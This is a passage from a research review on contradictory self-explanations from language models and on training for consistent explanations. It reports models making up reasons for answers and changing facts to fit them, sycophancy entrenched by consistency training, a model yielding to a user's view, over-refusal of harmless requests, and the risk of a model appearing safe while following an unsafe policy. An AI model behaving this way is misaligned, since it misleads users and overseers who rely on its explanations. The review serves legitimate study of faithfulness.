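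When support outweighs attack, the score moves towards 1, covering a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the difference between support and attack. The score of the complaint about the acting rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. When attack outweighs support, the score moves towards 0 in the same way. The recommendation's score falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × (0.92 − 0.4) = 0.34, so the system recommends against the film.

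The user likes the film and replies that the critics saw a badly dubbed version. Suppose the system scores this argument at 0.9. The complaint about the acting drops to 0.8 − 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.56, and the recommendation rises to 0.7 − 0.7 × (0.56 − 0.4) = 0.59. Both sides are now in favour, so the conflict is over. If the system had scored the user's argument at only 0.6, the recommendation would have reached 0.42 and the disagreement would have continued.

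The exchange keeps a shared record of the attacks and supports each side contributes, and each side adds what it learns to its private graph. The argument about dubbing weakens the complaint about the acting enough to reverse the conclusion, without refuting it. This is non-monotonic reasoning in which an argument can be weakened by degrees, whereas a specific rule either overrides a broader one or does not.

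Rago and colleagues tested several ways of choosing what to contribute, using simulated machines and simulated humans, some of which had cognitive biases. They found that the strongest argument is not always the most effective. One reason could be that each side scores arguments privately, so an argument that seems strong to the speaker may do little to persuade the listener.

They also assume that someone can represent both the model's reasoning and the person's as graphs of this kind. The simulated humans may not behave like real ones. A simulated human who learns a new argument changes only the scores connected to it, but most participants in the experiments by Vasileiou and colleagues revised more than the new information required.

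The conflict here is also about whether one decision is right, not whether explanations of different instances contradict each other. Settling it doesn't show who was right, because the system may persuade the user to drop a correct objection. A bank that used such a system would need to check its decisions against outside evidence, such as whether similar applicants repaid their loans.

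## Contradictory explanations from language models

A program can compare rules, equations and scored arguments, but language models explain their answers in free text, and readers may disagree about what it implies. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, give the example of Cassie, who hates coffee but buys it every day. This looks like a contradiction until one learns that she buys it for her colleagues. They used 275 pairs of sentences for which "contradiction" was the most common verdict among 100 annotators. On average, 62 of the 100 chose it, and they were not unanimous on any pair. They picked this dataset because its contradictions are contentious, so most contradictions are probably clearer.

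A language model also usually produces each answer without seeing the others. If two customers ask about their loans in separate conversations, the model explains the second decision without access to its explanation of the first. A model's general statements about itself have the same problem. In an example from *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to avoid such contradictions, a model claims that it will not respond to requests involving discrimination. The claim is true only if the model refuses such requests in other conversations.

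Showing the model its earlier explanation might not solve this. Chan and colleagues asked 13 language models to reconcile contradictory sentences by adding an explanation. Another language model judged that the best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded for about 63 per cent of 195 pairs. A model with this skill could also explain away a contradiction between two of its own explanations, even if neither was faithful.

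### Searching for a contradiction

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, built an early automatic search for contradictory explanations. They tested a model that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The model first writes an explanation, and a separate network then chooses the label from the explanation alone. The search has four steps:

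1. The model explains its label for a pair of sentences. The premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair" entails "A guy is outside in the snow", it wrote, because "Snowboarding is done outside."
2. A program lists statements that contradict the explanation. It deletes "not", or moves the content into a sentence pattern typical of another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
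3. A second model, trained to work backwards, takes the premise and one of these statements. It proposes a new hypothesis that might lead the original model to give that statement as its explanation.
4. The original model labels and explains the new pair. The search succeeds if the explanation exactly matches a statement on the list.

In the snowboarder example, the second model generated the statement "The guy is outside". The original model labeled this a contradiction of the premise, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

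Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. Some of the new hypotheses made little sense, such as one about a kid "riding a helmet with a helmet". Camburu and colleagues checked 100 by hand and judged 82 realistic, which leaves about 443 contradictions, or a success rate of 4.51 per cent. Because the search looks for inputs that cause contradictions, this rate doesn't measure how often users would meet one. The search also misses any contradiction that the model words differently from the list. When Camburu and colleagues instead read through explanations looking for contradictions, they found none in three attempts.

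A contradiction between explanations doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. Suppose a model is given a picture and answers "yes" to "Is there an animal in the image?", explaining that there is a dog. Asked whether the same picture shows a husky, it answers "no", explaining that there is no dog. The model may have recognised the dog when processing the first question and missed it when processing the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the error would be in how the model processes images.

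Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, sped up the search by changing how it contradicts an explanation. Their program adds or removes "not", replaces an adjective or adverb with its opposite, or replaces the last noun with an unrelated one, such as "plant" for "human". It takes the opposites and unrelated nouns from a public database of common knowledge. On one model, the older search produced 24 million contradictory statements in ten days and succeeded for 2.19 per cent of the test pairs. The new search produced 88,000 in 40 minutes and succeeded for 12.88 per cent.

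One contradiction the search found concerns a man riding a dirt bike. The model labelled the statement that he "is on a motorbike" true, with the explanation that a dirt bike is a motorbike, but labelled the statement that he "is riding a motorbike" false, with the explanation that a dirt bike is not a motorbike. Higher-rated explanations were not always more consistent. On a set of common-sense questions, people rated one model's explanations at 0.55 out of 1 and another's at 0.43, but the search succeeded more than twice as often against the higher-rated model (0.95 against 0.42 per cent).

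### Predicting the model's next answer

The search can recognise only contradictions that it has written down in advance. A more general test treats an explanation as a commitment about other inputs and checks whether the model keeps it. A reader uses the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions, and researchers compare the predictions with the real answers. Chen and colleagues, whose eagle example appeared earlier, call this counterfactual simulatability. They define an explanation's precision as

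precision = (1 / |C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)],

where C* is the set of follow-up questions whose answers the reader can infer from the explanation, h(x′) is the reader's prediction for question x′, and o(x′) is the model's answer. The term in square brackets counts 1 if the two are the same and 0 if not.

Suppose a model explains that all birds can fly, and the follow-up questions are whether sparrows, ravens, penguins and bats can fly. The explanation implies "yes" for the three birds and no answer for bats, so C* contains the three bird questions. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and ravens but "no" for penguins, the precision is 2/3.

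On factual yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI models, had a precision of 77 to 84 per cent, so about one in five predictions that people based on an explanation did not match the model's answer. GPT-4, for example, explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered "no". Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation, so people could not use plausibility to judge whether the model's other answers would be consistent with it.

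High precision doesn't show that the explanation helped, because a reader may be able to guess the answers without it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tested this with language models as readers. On several datasets, readers given only the names of the possible classes agreed with the model more than 70 per cent of the time.

Mayne and colleagues allow for such guessing by having each reader predict the same answer with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

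gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30 per cent. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. In most pairs, the first question described a person from a real dataset, and the follow-up described another person from the same dataset who differed in at most two features. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as readers.

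Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The average gain was highest for predicting diabetes (43 per cent) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6 per cent). One of these dilemmas is the case in which GPT-5.2 swerved after explaining that it would not take active measures. Depending on the model, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five readers to the wrong answer.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This reduced the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. A model's own explanation therefore contains some information about the model that an unrelated model's explanation lacks, but most of the gain comes from having any sensible explanation of the same answer.

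People may benefit less than these automated readers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When the volunteers saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When language models made the predictions, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weaker one. Some volunteers dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was unrelated to GPT-4's next answer.

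Readers don't need to infer a model's commitments if the model states them outright. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three language models whether two records describe the same thing, and what change would reverse the answer. For two camera records, a model might reply that they don't match but would if "D850" became "D750". Anyone can test this by making the change and asking again. Across ten datasets, they found that the models' explanations often changed with the prompt and poorly matched the changes that actually reversed their decisions, so vague wording is not the only reason self-explanations fail.

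### Asking a question and its reverse

Asking a model a question and its reverse is a simple test for contradictions, because the answer to one determines the answer to the other. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models and compared the reasoning each model wrote before answering. The questions were about how places, films, books and other things compare, and each model answered each question ten times.

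One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" again, on the grounds that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" 198 times to the first question and 126 times to the second.

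Preferring the more specific explanation can't resolve this contradiction, because both explanations are about the same two places and neither is narrower. The questions differ only in the order of the names, which neither explanation mentions.

To exclude random mistakes and count only systematic contradictions, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question in general, and the correct answer to the question it got wrong more often had to go against this leaning. The table gives the results for some of the models. Newer models have since replaced all of those listed.

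| Model | Pairs with a systematic contradiction |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Models that reason at length before answering generally contradicted themselves less, but the lowest contradiction rate was partly due to the model sometimes not answering. With a short limit on its thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear answer at least once for 27 per cent of the questions. With a much longer limit, this fell to 6.5 per cent, but the contradiction rate rose slightly because the model made up reasons for answers it had previously declined to give. The argumentation explainers have the same trade-off between leaving some instances unexplained and risking a contradiction.

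Models often contradicted themselves by changing a fact, such as a film's release date, so that the same answer seemed right both times. In other cases they kept the facts and changed the argument, as with the river. Among models with at least 30 contradictory pairs, the median share of pairs in which only the facts changed was 52 per cent, and the median share in which only the argument changed was 18 per cent.

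### Agreement between different models

A similar-sounding test measures whether models agree more often when given the same reasoning. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, took the reasoning that one model had written about a problem, removed any explicit statement of the answer, and gave it to other models. On 100 medical calculations, two models agreed in 25 per cent of cases without any reasoning and in up to 66 per cent with shared reasoning.

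This agreement includes cases in which the shared reasoning led the models to the same wrong answer. It also doesn't show whether the first model would follow its own reasoning on another problem. Gemini's argument about continents might well lead five other models to conclude that the salt flat is not south of the river, and it would still contradict Gemini's argument about hemispheres. In a study with 15 participants, people tended to prefer the explanations that produced more agreement, so an explanation could both produce agreement and appeal to people without being consistent.

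### Whether the tests only measure sensitivity to wording

All the tests of a single model involve changing an input and observing the effect on the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that these perturbation tests are unsuitable for language models' self-explanations. The tests assume that a model treats similar inputs similarly, but removing a comma can change a language model's answer. A changed answer may therefore be a reaction to the wording, unrelated to the reasons in the explanation. The model may also ignore the input and rely on its training. Some models still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have deleted every word that expresses it.

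The objection is strongest against tests that delete words, which produce unnatural text, and against conclusions from a single run. However, an explanation is still at fault if it leaves out the model's sensitivity to wording. If the order of two names decides the answer about the river, an explanation about hemispheres omits the real cause. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that if an explanation attributes the answer to certain words, and removing those words doesn't change the answer, this can count as evidence against the explanation.

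The objection is weak against the higher rates in the reversed-question test, which counts only errors in the direction of the model's general leaning. Chance reactions to wording would not consistently push a model towards the same answer. When Arcuschin and colleagues varied how much randomness GPT-4o-mini used in its answers, its rate stayed between 12.7 and 13.7 per cent. They filtered out ambiguous questions, but estimate that about 2 per cent of the remaining dataset is ambiguous. Ambiguity could therefore account for rates below 2 per cent, including those of all the best models.

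The way a test reverses a question can also affect the model's answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that a negated question such as "Is it not correct that…?" can encourage a model to agree with the person asking. Arcuschin and colleagues avoided this by swapping the names and leaving the rest of the question unchanged.

It is less certain that the models were making up reasons for an answer they had already chosen. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change of wording might make a model recall different facts. Each explanation could then be faithful to its own run, as with the dog in the picture. Differences in recall can't explain the pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, but those are the minority.

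The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured also hold up. Most of their questions kept the same sentence pattern and changed only a person's details, and readers with and without the explanation had to predict the same answers. To measure the effect of randomness, Mayne and colleagues had two of the models answer the follow-ups many times. A perfect reader, who always predicted the most common answer, would have achieved a gain of 78 per cent for the first model and 91 per cent for the second. The actual gains were about 35 per cent, so randomness accounts for roughly a third of the shortfall from 100 per cent for the first model and a seventh for the second. Their individual examples are weaker evidence, because each model answered each question only once. GPT-5.2's choice to swerve could have been chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on that question.

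The contradictions found by the automatic searches are still contradictions, but they show less. "On a motorbike" and "riding a motorbike" mean almost the same, so the wording probably did cause the model in the dirt-bike example to change its answer. A dirt bike can't both be and not be a motorbike, so one of the model's two explanations must be false. But this doesn't prove that either explanation misdescribed how the model reached its answer.

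Results about how much explanations help people can depend heavily on the kind of follow-up question a researcher chooses. Before seeing any explanation, Hong and Roth's volunteers predicted 82 per cent of answers correctly when the follow-up only changed a word like "all" to "some", but 36 per cent when it reversed an assumption in the original question.

A test could measure sensitivity to wording separately by asking each question several times, both in its original form and in paraphrases. If the answers to "Is the river south of the salt flat?" varied as much between paraphrases as between the question and its reverse, the model would be unreliable on that topic. If they changed only when the names were swapped, the order of the names would be the likely cause, and an explanation that didn't mention it would be incomplete.

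## Training language models to explain themselves consistently

Developers can also use the tests for contradictory explanations in training, by rewarding a model when its explanations agree with its other answers. This training changes the model itself, whereas specificity and argumentation change only how people read or select its explanations.

### Finetuning on answers that agree with an explanation

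Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, developed an early method of this kind. Finetuning means training an existing model further on selected examples, and here other language models wrote the examples:

1. GPT-4 read a question with its explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly". It wrote follow-up questions that the explanation should settle, such as whether penguins can fly.
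2. Claude 2 answered the follow-ups from the first explanation, or replied "unknown" if the explanation didn't settle them.
3. LLaMA-2, a small open model from Meta, trained on the results.

In the second step, Claude 2 had instructions to keep to the first explanation even if that explanation made false claims. The example answer about penguins is therefore that all birds can fly, so penguins can fly. A non-monotonic reasoner would keep the general rule and add an exception, but this training teaches the model to apply the rule without exceptions.

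Chen and colleagues measured consistency with the precision score described earlier, using a language model as the reader.

| | Four datasets used in training | Seven other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency before | 66.7% | 76.1% |
| Consistency after | 73.3% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy before | 56.1% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy after | 58.8% | 68.8% |

About half of the consistency gain carried over to seven datasets the model had not trained on. Average accuracy rose too, though it fell on three of the seven. When LLaMA-2 wrote its own training examples for one dataset, consistency still improved by 4.4 per cent but accuracy fell by 5.4 per cent. Some of the accuracy gains in the main experiment may therefore have come from the stronger models that wrote the examples.

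### Rewarding agreement between a rule and a response

*Self-CTRL* uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each training example pairs a question about how the model behaves in a certain kind of case with a concrete case of that kind. The model answers each prompt without seeing its answer to the other, and a scoring function φ measures how well the two answers agree.

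In explanation training, the model writes several explanations, and φ scores each against the model's most probable response to the concrete case. Behaviour training does the reverse, scoring several responses against the most probable explanation. The two can also run together, with the combined loss

L = λ L_behaviour + (1 − λ) L_explanation,

where λ is 1 for behaviour training, 0 for explanation training and 0.5 for the mixed version.

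The first task tests whether a model can report probabilities that it has learned only by example. Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 50 coins, it also learned to state the probability. Explanation training then covered 40 of the other coins, and the last ten stayed out as a test. If the model produces h heads and t tails for a coin and states a probability p, the score is

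φ = [h log p + t log(1 − p)] / (h + t).

Suppose the model produces 70 heads and 30 tails. If it states a 0.7 probability of heads, it scores −0.61. Stating 0.5 scores −0.69, and stating 0.9 scores −0.76. The score is highest when the stated probability matches the share of heads in the model's own flips.

The researchers compared the stated probabilities with the flips using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than stating the average for every coin. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 for the 40 coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 for the ten test coins. The test result was close to the 0.62 of a model that had learned the correct probabilities of the 40 coins directly. Ten coins are a small test, but the model had learned something more general than 40 separate answers.

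In the second task, the model describes how it handles a category of sensitive requests, such as those involving personal information, stating what it won't write, what it will write, and under what conditions. Eight copies of the model then judge whether its response to one such request follows the stated rule, and φ is their average score. Training used 756 requests from eight categories.

The researchers tested the rules in two ways, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as an outside reader. First, Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the rule. Second, it wrote new requests that the model should refuse under the rule, and the researchers checked whether the model refused them. The table gives the gain in prediction, as defined in Mayne and colleagues' study, and the results of HarmBench, which measures how often harmful requests succeed.

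| Version | Gain from reading the rule | Expected refusals that occurred | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −9% | 36% | 15% |
| Explanation training | 81% | 92% | below 15% |
| Mixed training | 66% | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour training | −29% | 62% | 0.5% |

Explanation training made the rules much more useful for prediction. Behaviour training made the model much safer, but the rules then misled the reader more than before. The model had become more cautious in general, so Gemini could predict 78.5 per cent of its responses without any rule, up from 73 per cent. The rules were still as vague and did not improve its predictions. Behaviour training also made the model refuse 10 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent.

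Two baselines used the same training procedure but judged explanations and responses separately. At each version's best point in training, the jury's average score on new requests was 0.84 for explanation training, against 0.42 for its baseline, and 0.77 for behaviour training, against 0.61 for its baseline. However, the behaviour baseline did slightly better than behaviour training on the refusals that Gemini expected, so comparing responses with a stated rule brought no advantage there.

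The jury's scores also rose for hate speech and requests involving vulnerable audiences, two categories absent from training. The researchers did not test prompts designed to trick the model, and they warn that the method may miss rare behaviour.

### Comparing the words behind an answer and its explanation

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) looks for agreement within a single case, by checking whether an explanation depends on the same words in the question as the answer did. In one example, a model's answer, "windy", depends mainly on the words "sails" and "windy". Its best explanation depends on the same words, while its worst puts more weight on "calm seas".

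They first use LIME to give each word in the question a weight for its effect on the answer, and another for its effect on the explanation. They then rank the words by each set of weights and compare the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is about 0 for unrelated rankings. The model writes five explanations per answer, and the ones with the highest and lowest correlations form a pair. Training on many such pairs with direct preference optimisation makes the explanation with the higher correlation more likely relative to the other.

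On a set of common-sense questions, this raised the average correlation for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.182 to 0.206. The average for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.050 to 0.079, and accuracy barely changed. These are small gains from a low starting point. Ordinary finetuning on only the best explanations lowered the average to 0.107, so the improvement depended on contrasting them with bad ones.

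The gains carried over to two other sets of questions, but not to other ways of measuring which words matter. Admoni and colleagues also compared LIME's ranking of the five explanations with the ranking from a method based on gradients. The two rankings had the same top explanation about 20 per cent of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60 per cent. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree as much, though Admoni and colleagues describe this as moderate agreement. Unless the two methods measure quite different things, at least one must therefore be a poor guide to which explanation is most faithful.

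Even a perfect score would not prevent contradictions between cases. Suppose a bank's model relied on age when it accepted one applicant and on salary when it rejected another. The explanations "because age is at most 45" and "because salary is at most 50K" would both cite what the model relied on, but they would conflict for a 30-year-old who earns 40K.

### Changing the explanation or changing the behaviour

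A model can become more consistent by explaining its answers better or by changing its answers to fit its explanations. Chen and colleagues give an example of each. In one, the model explained an answer about a television series by claiming that shows are typically cancelled after three seasons. None of its answers to related questions fitted this claim, and finetuning led it to give a more precise explanation. In the other, the model explained which of two films came out later by giving their release dates. Finetuning left this explanation unchanged, but its consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the model's answers to related questions changed.

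The second change was an improvement, since the dates were right. But someone auditing a lending model wants to know how it already makes decisions. If training changes the decisions to fit the explanations, the audit describes a different model from the one that turned customers down. Self-CTRL's explanation training therefore penalizes drift in the model's responses.

Admoni and colleagues checked this by having the trained model explain the untrained model's answers. For the larger of their two Llama models, most of the gain remained (the correlation was 0.202, compared with 0.206 when the trained model gave both the answers and the explanations). For the smaller one, the correlation rose from 0.225 to 0.247 when the trained model did both, but only to 0.227 when it gave just the explanations, so nearly all of the gain depended on the trained model also giving the answers.

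In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model when the reasoning it writes before an answer helps a second model, the reader, predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In many cases the change removes a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. To see where an improvement comes from, they use a more direct control, in which a reader predicts the new answer from the original answer alone. If this reader improves too, the model's answers have become easier to predict, and the reasoning may be no more informative than before.

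The improvement came from the reasoning in six of eight comparisons and from more predictable answers in the other two. The method worked best for cues. On one dataset, the share of cue-driven answers that the reader detected rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. In one case, a user asked whether eating a husband's last donut was wrong and said they thought it wasn't. After training, the model wrote that it would normally call this unacceptable but would adjust its answer to the user's view.

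Accuracy on more general follow-up questions improved by only about two percentage points. Training on cues carried over to new cues in favour of an answer, but hardly at all to cues against one. It also did not carry over to general questions, or vice versa.

Training a model to behave consistently can make a bad habit more stable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied models that researchers had deliberately given faults. Training them to give more consistent outputs reduced some faults, such as exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, but strengthened sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which a model can do consistently. The paper recommends correcting such habits before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

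In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for consistency training in general, but accept that it could make models rigid where the context should matter. They also acknowledge that a model could become consistent by following an unsafe policy while appearing safe under scrutiny. They reply that deception becomes harder to sustain when training checks a model's explanations against its behaviour in many different situations. This is plausible, but it depends on the training including the situations in which the model would behave badly.

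### Vague explanations

An explanation that implies very little is consistent with almost any behaviour. In early versions of the experiment on sensitive requests, the model often gave "be safe" as its principle in every category. This may be true by the model's own standard of safety, but a reader can't use it to predict which requests the model will refuse. A model could also score well by stating that it refuses everything and then doing so.

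*Self-CTRL* uses several controls against this. The prompt requires specific criteria, and the categories are meant not to overlap. The eight judges receive instructions based on conflicting moral theories, so a vague rule should make them disagree and lower the average score. Behaviour training also penalises refusals that the rule doesn't require.

These controls leave a gap, because the judges decide whether a response follows the rule, not whether the rule predicts the response. "I will not give recipes for explosives" is compatible with both writing a holiday plan and refusing to write one. The judges were instructed to fail irrelevant rules, but they did not always do so. In one example, the model was asked how it handles requests about human control over AI. After explanation training, it said that it would not give instructions for hacking credit card systems or for physical harm.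 It then wrote a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. The model received a perfect score even though its rule, while specific, was not about human control over AI.

Rules like this also make the 92 per cent in the table easier to achieve. If a rule mentions only serious crimes, the requests that Gemini writes from it will tend to be ones that most models refuse. The 400 borderline requests are a better test because Gemini wrote them without seeing the rules. The gain of 81 per cent on those requests means that accuracy rose from about 73 to 95 per cent. Part of this large improvement may come from simply telling the reader that the model will help with almost anything short of a serious crime. Giving the reader one fixed sentence saying this, instead of the rules, would show how much the separate rules add.

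The training data can also make vagueness harder to detect. Qwen3-8B, a second model in the study, complied with most of the training requests from the start. Its responses therefore gave almost no evidence about when it would refuse, and a vague rule scored as well as a precise one. The training did little to help readers predict the model's refusals. The researchers conclude that the data must include both requests the model would refuse and requests it would comply with, and leave this for future work.

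The other methods vary in how well they discourage vagueness. Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between an explanation's length and its consistency, so the model could not raise its score by simply writing less. But a long explanation can be vague too, and their measure ignores questions an explanation doesn't settle. Admoni and colleagues asked three people to rate the plausibility of explanations from before and after training. The average ratings were 2.92 before and 2.88 after, out of 3, which suggests that the explanations stayed readable but not that they were specific.

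Hase and Potts have a stronger safeguard. For general follow-up questions, they select ones that the reader and the model would answer differently, so the reader has to rely on the model's reasoning. They also give more weight in training to reasoning that changes whether the reader's prediction is right, so vague reasoning earns little reward. The coin task avoids the problem by requiring a number. A model that states 0.5 for every coin loses points on every coin that isn't fair.

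### Taking an explanation back

These methods all train for agreement in advance, and none trains a model to withdraw or qualify an explanation it has already given. Self-CTRL has the model state the conditions under which a rule applies, so an explanation can include exceptions from the start. But training never shows the model an earlier explanation next to a response that conflicts with it, so the model gets no practice in deciding what to give up.

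In the closest result, a model's explanations changed along with its behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained a model to say how its answer would change if a cue were absent. The training examples described the model's behaviour before training, but training changed that behaviour slightly, so some examples became out of date. With a penalty that limited this drift, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than the old behaviour described in the examples. Where the two differed, the explanations matched the current behaviour in 79, 82 and 63 per cent of cases on three tasks. Without the penalty, they matched the old behaviour better.

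When Guo and colleagues changed the model's behaviour with further training, its explanations changed too, without new examples. There is also some evidence that such self-knowledge transfers to new settings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and the models also improved on prompts with planted hints, which the training had left out.

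This helps keep explanations up to date, but it doesn't revise the ones already given. The updated model gives a new explanation to the next person who asks, while someone who still relies on the old one doesn't learn that it no longer holds, or which parts of it are still correct.

Training a model to revise its explanations would need different examples. The model could see its earlier explanation, "all birds can fly", and its later answer that penguins cannot, then write a corrected explanation. A reader would use the correction to predict the model's answers about other birds. A good correction would change the prediction for ostriches but not for sparrows. Testing on new birds would expose a model that only added "except penguins", because the reader would still predict that it says ostriches can fly.
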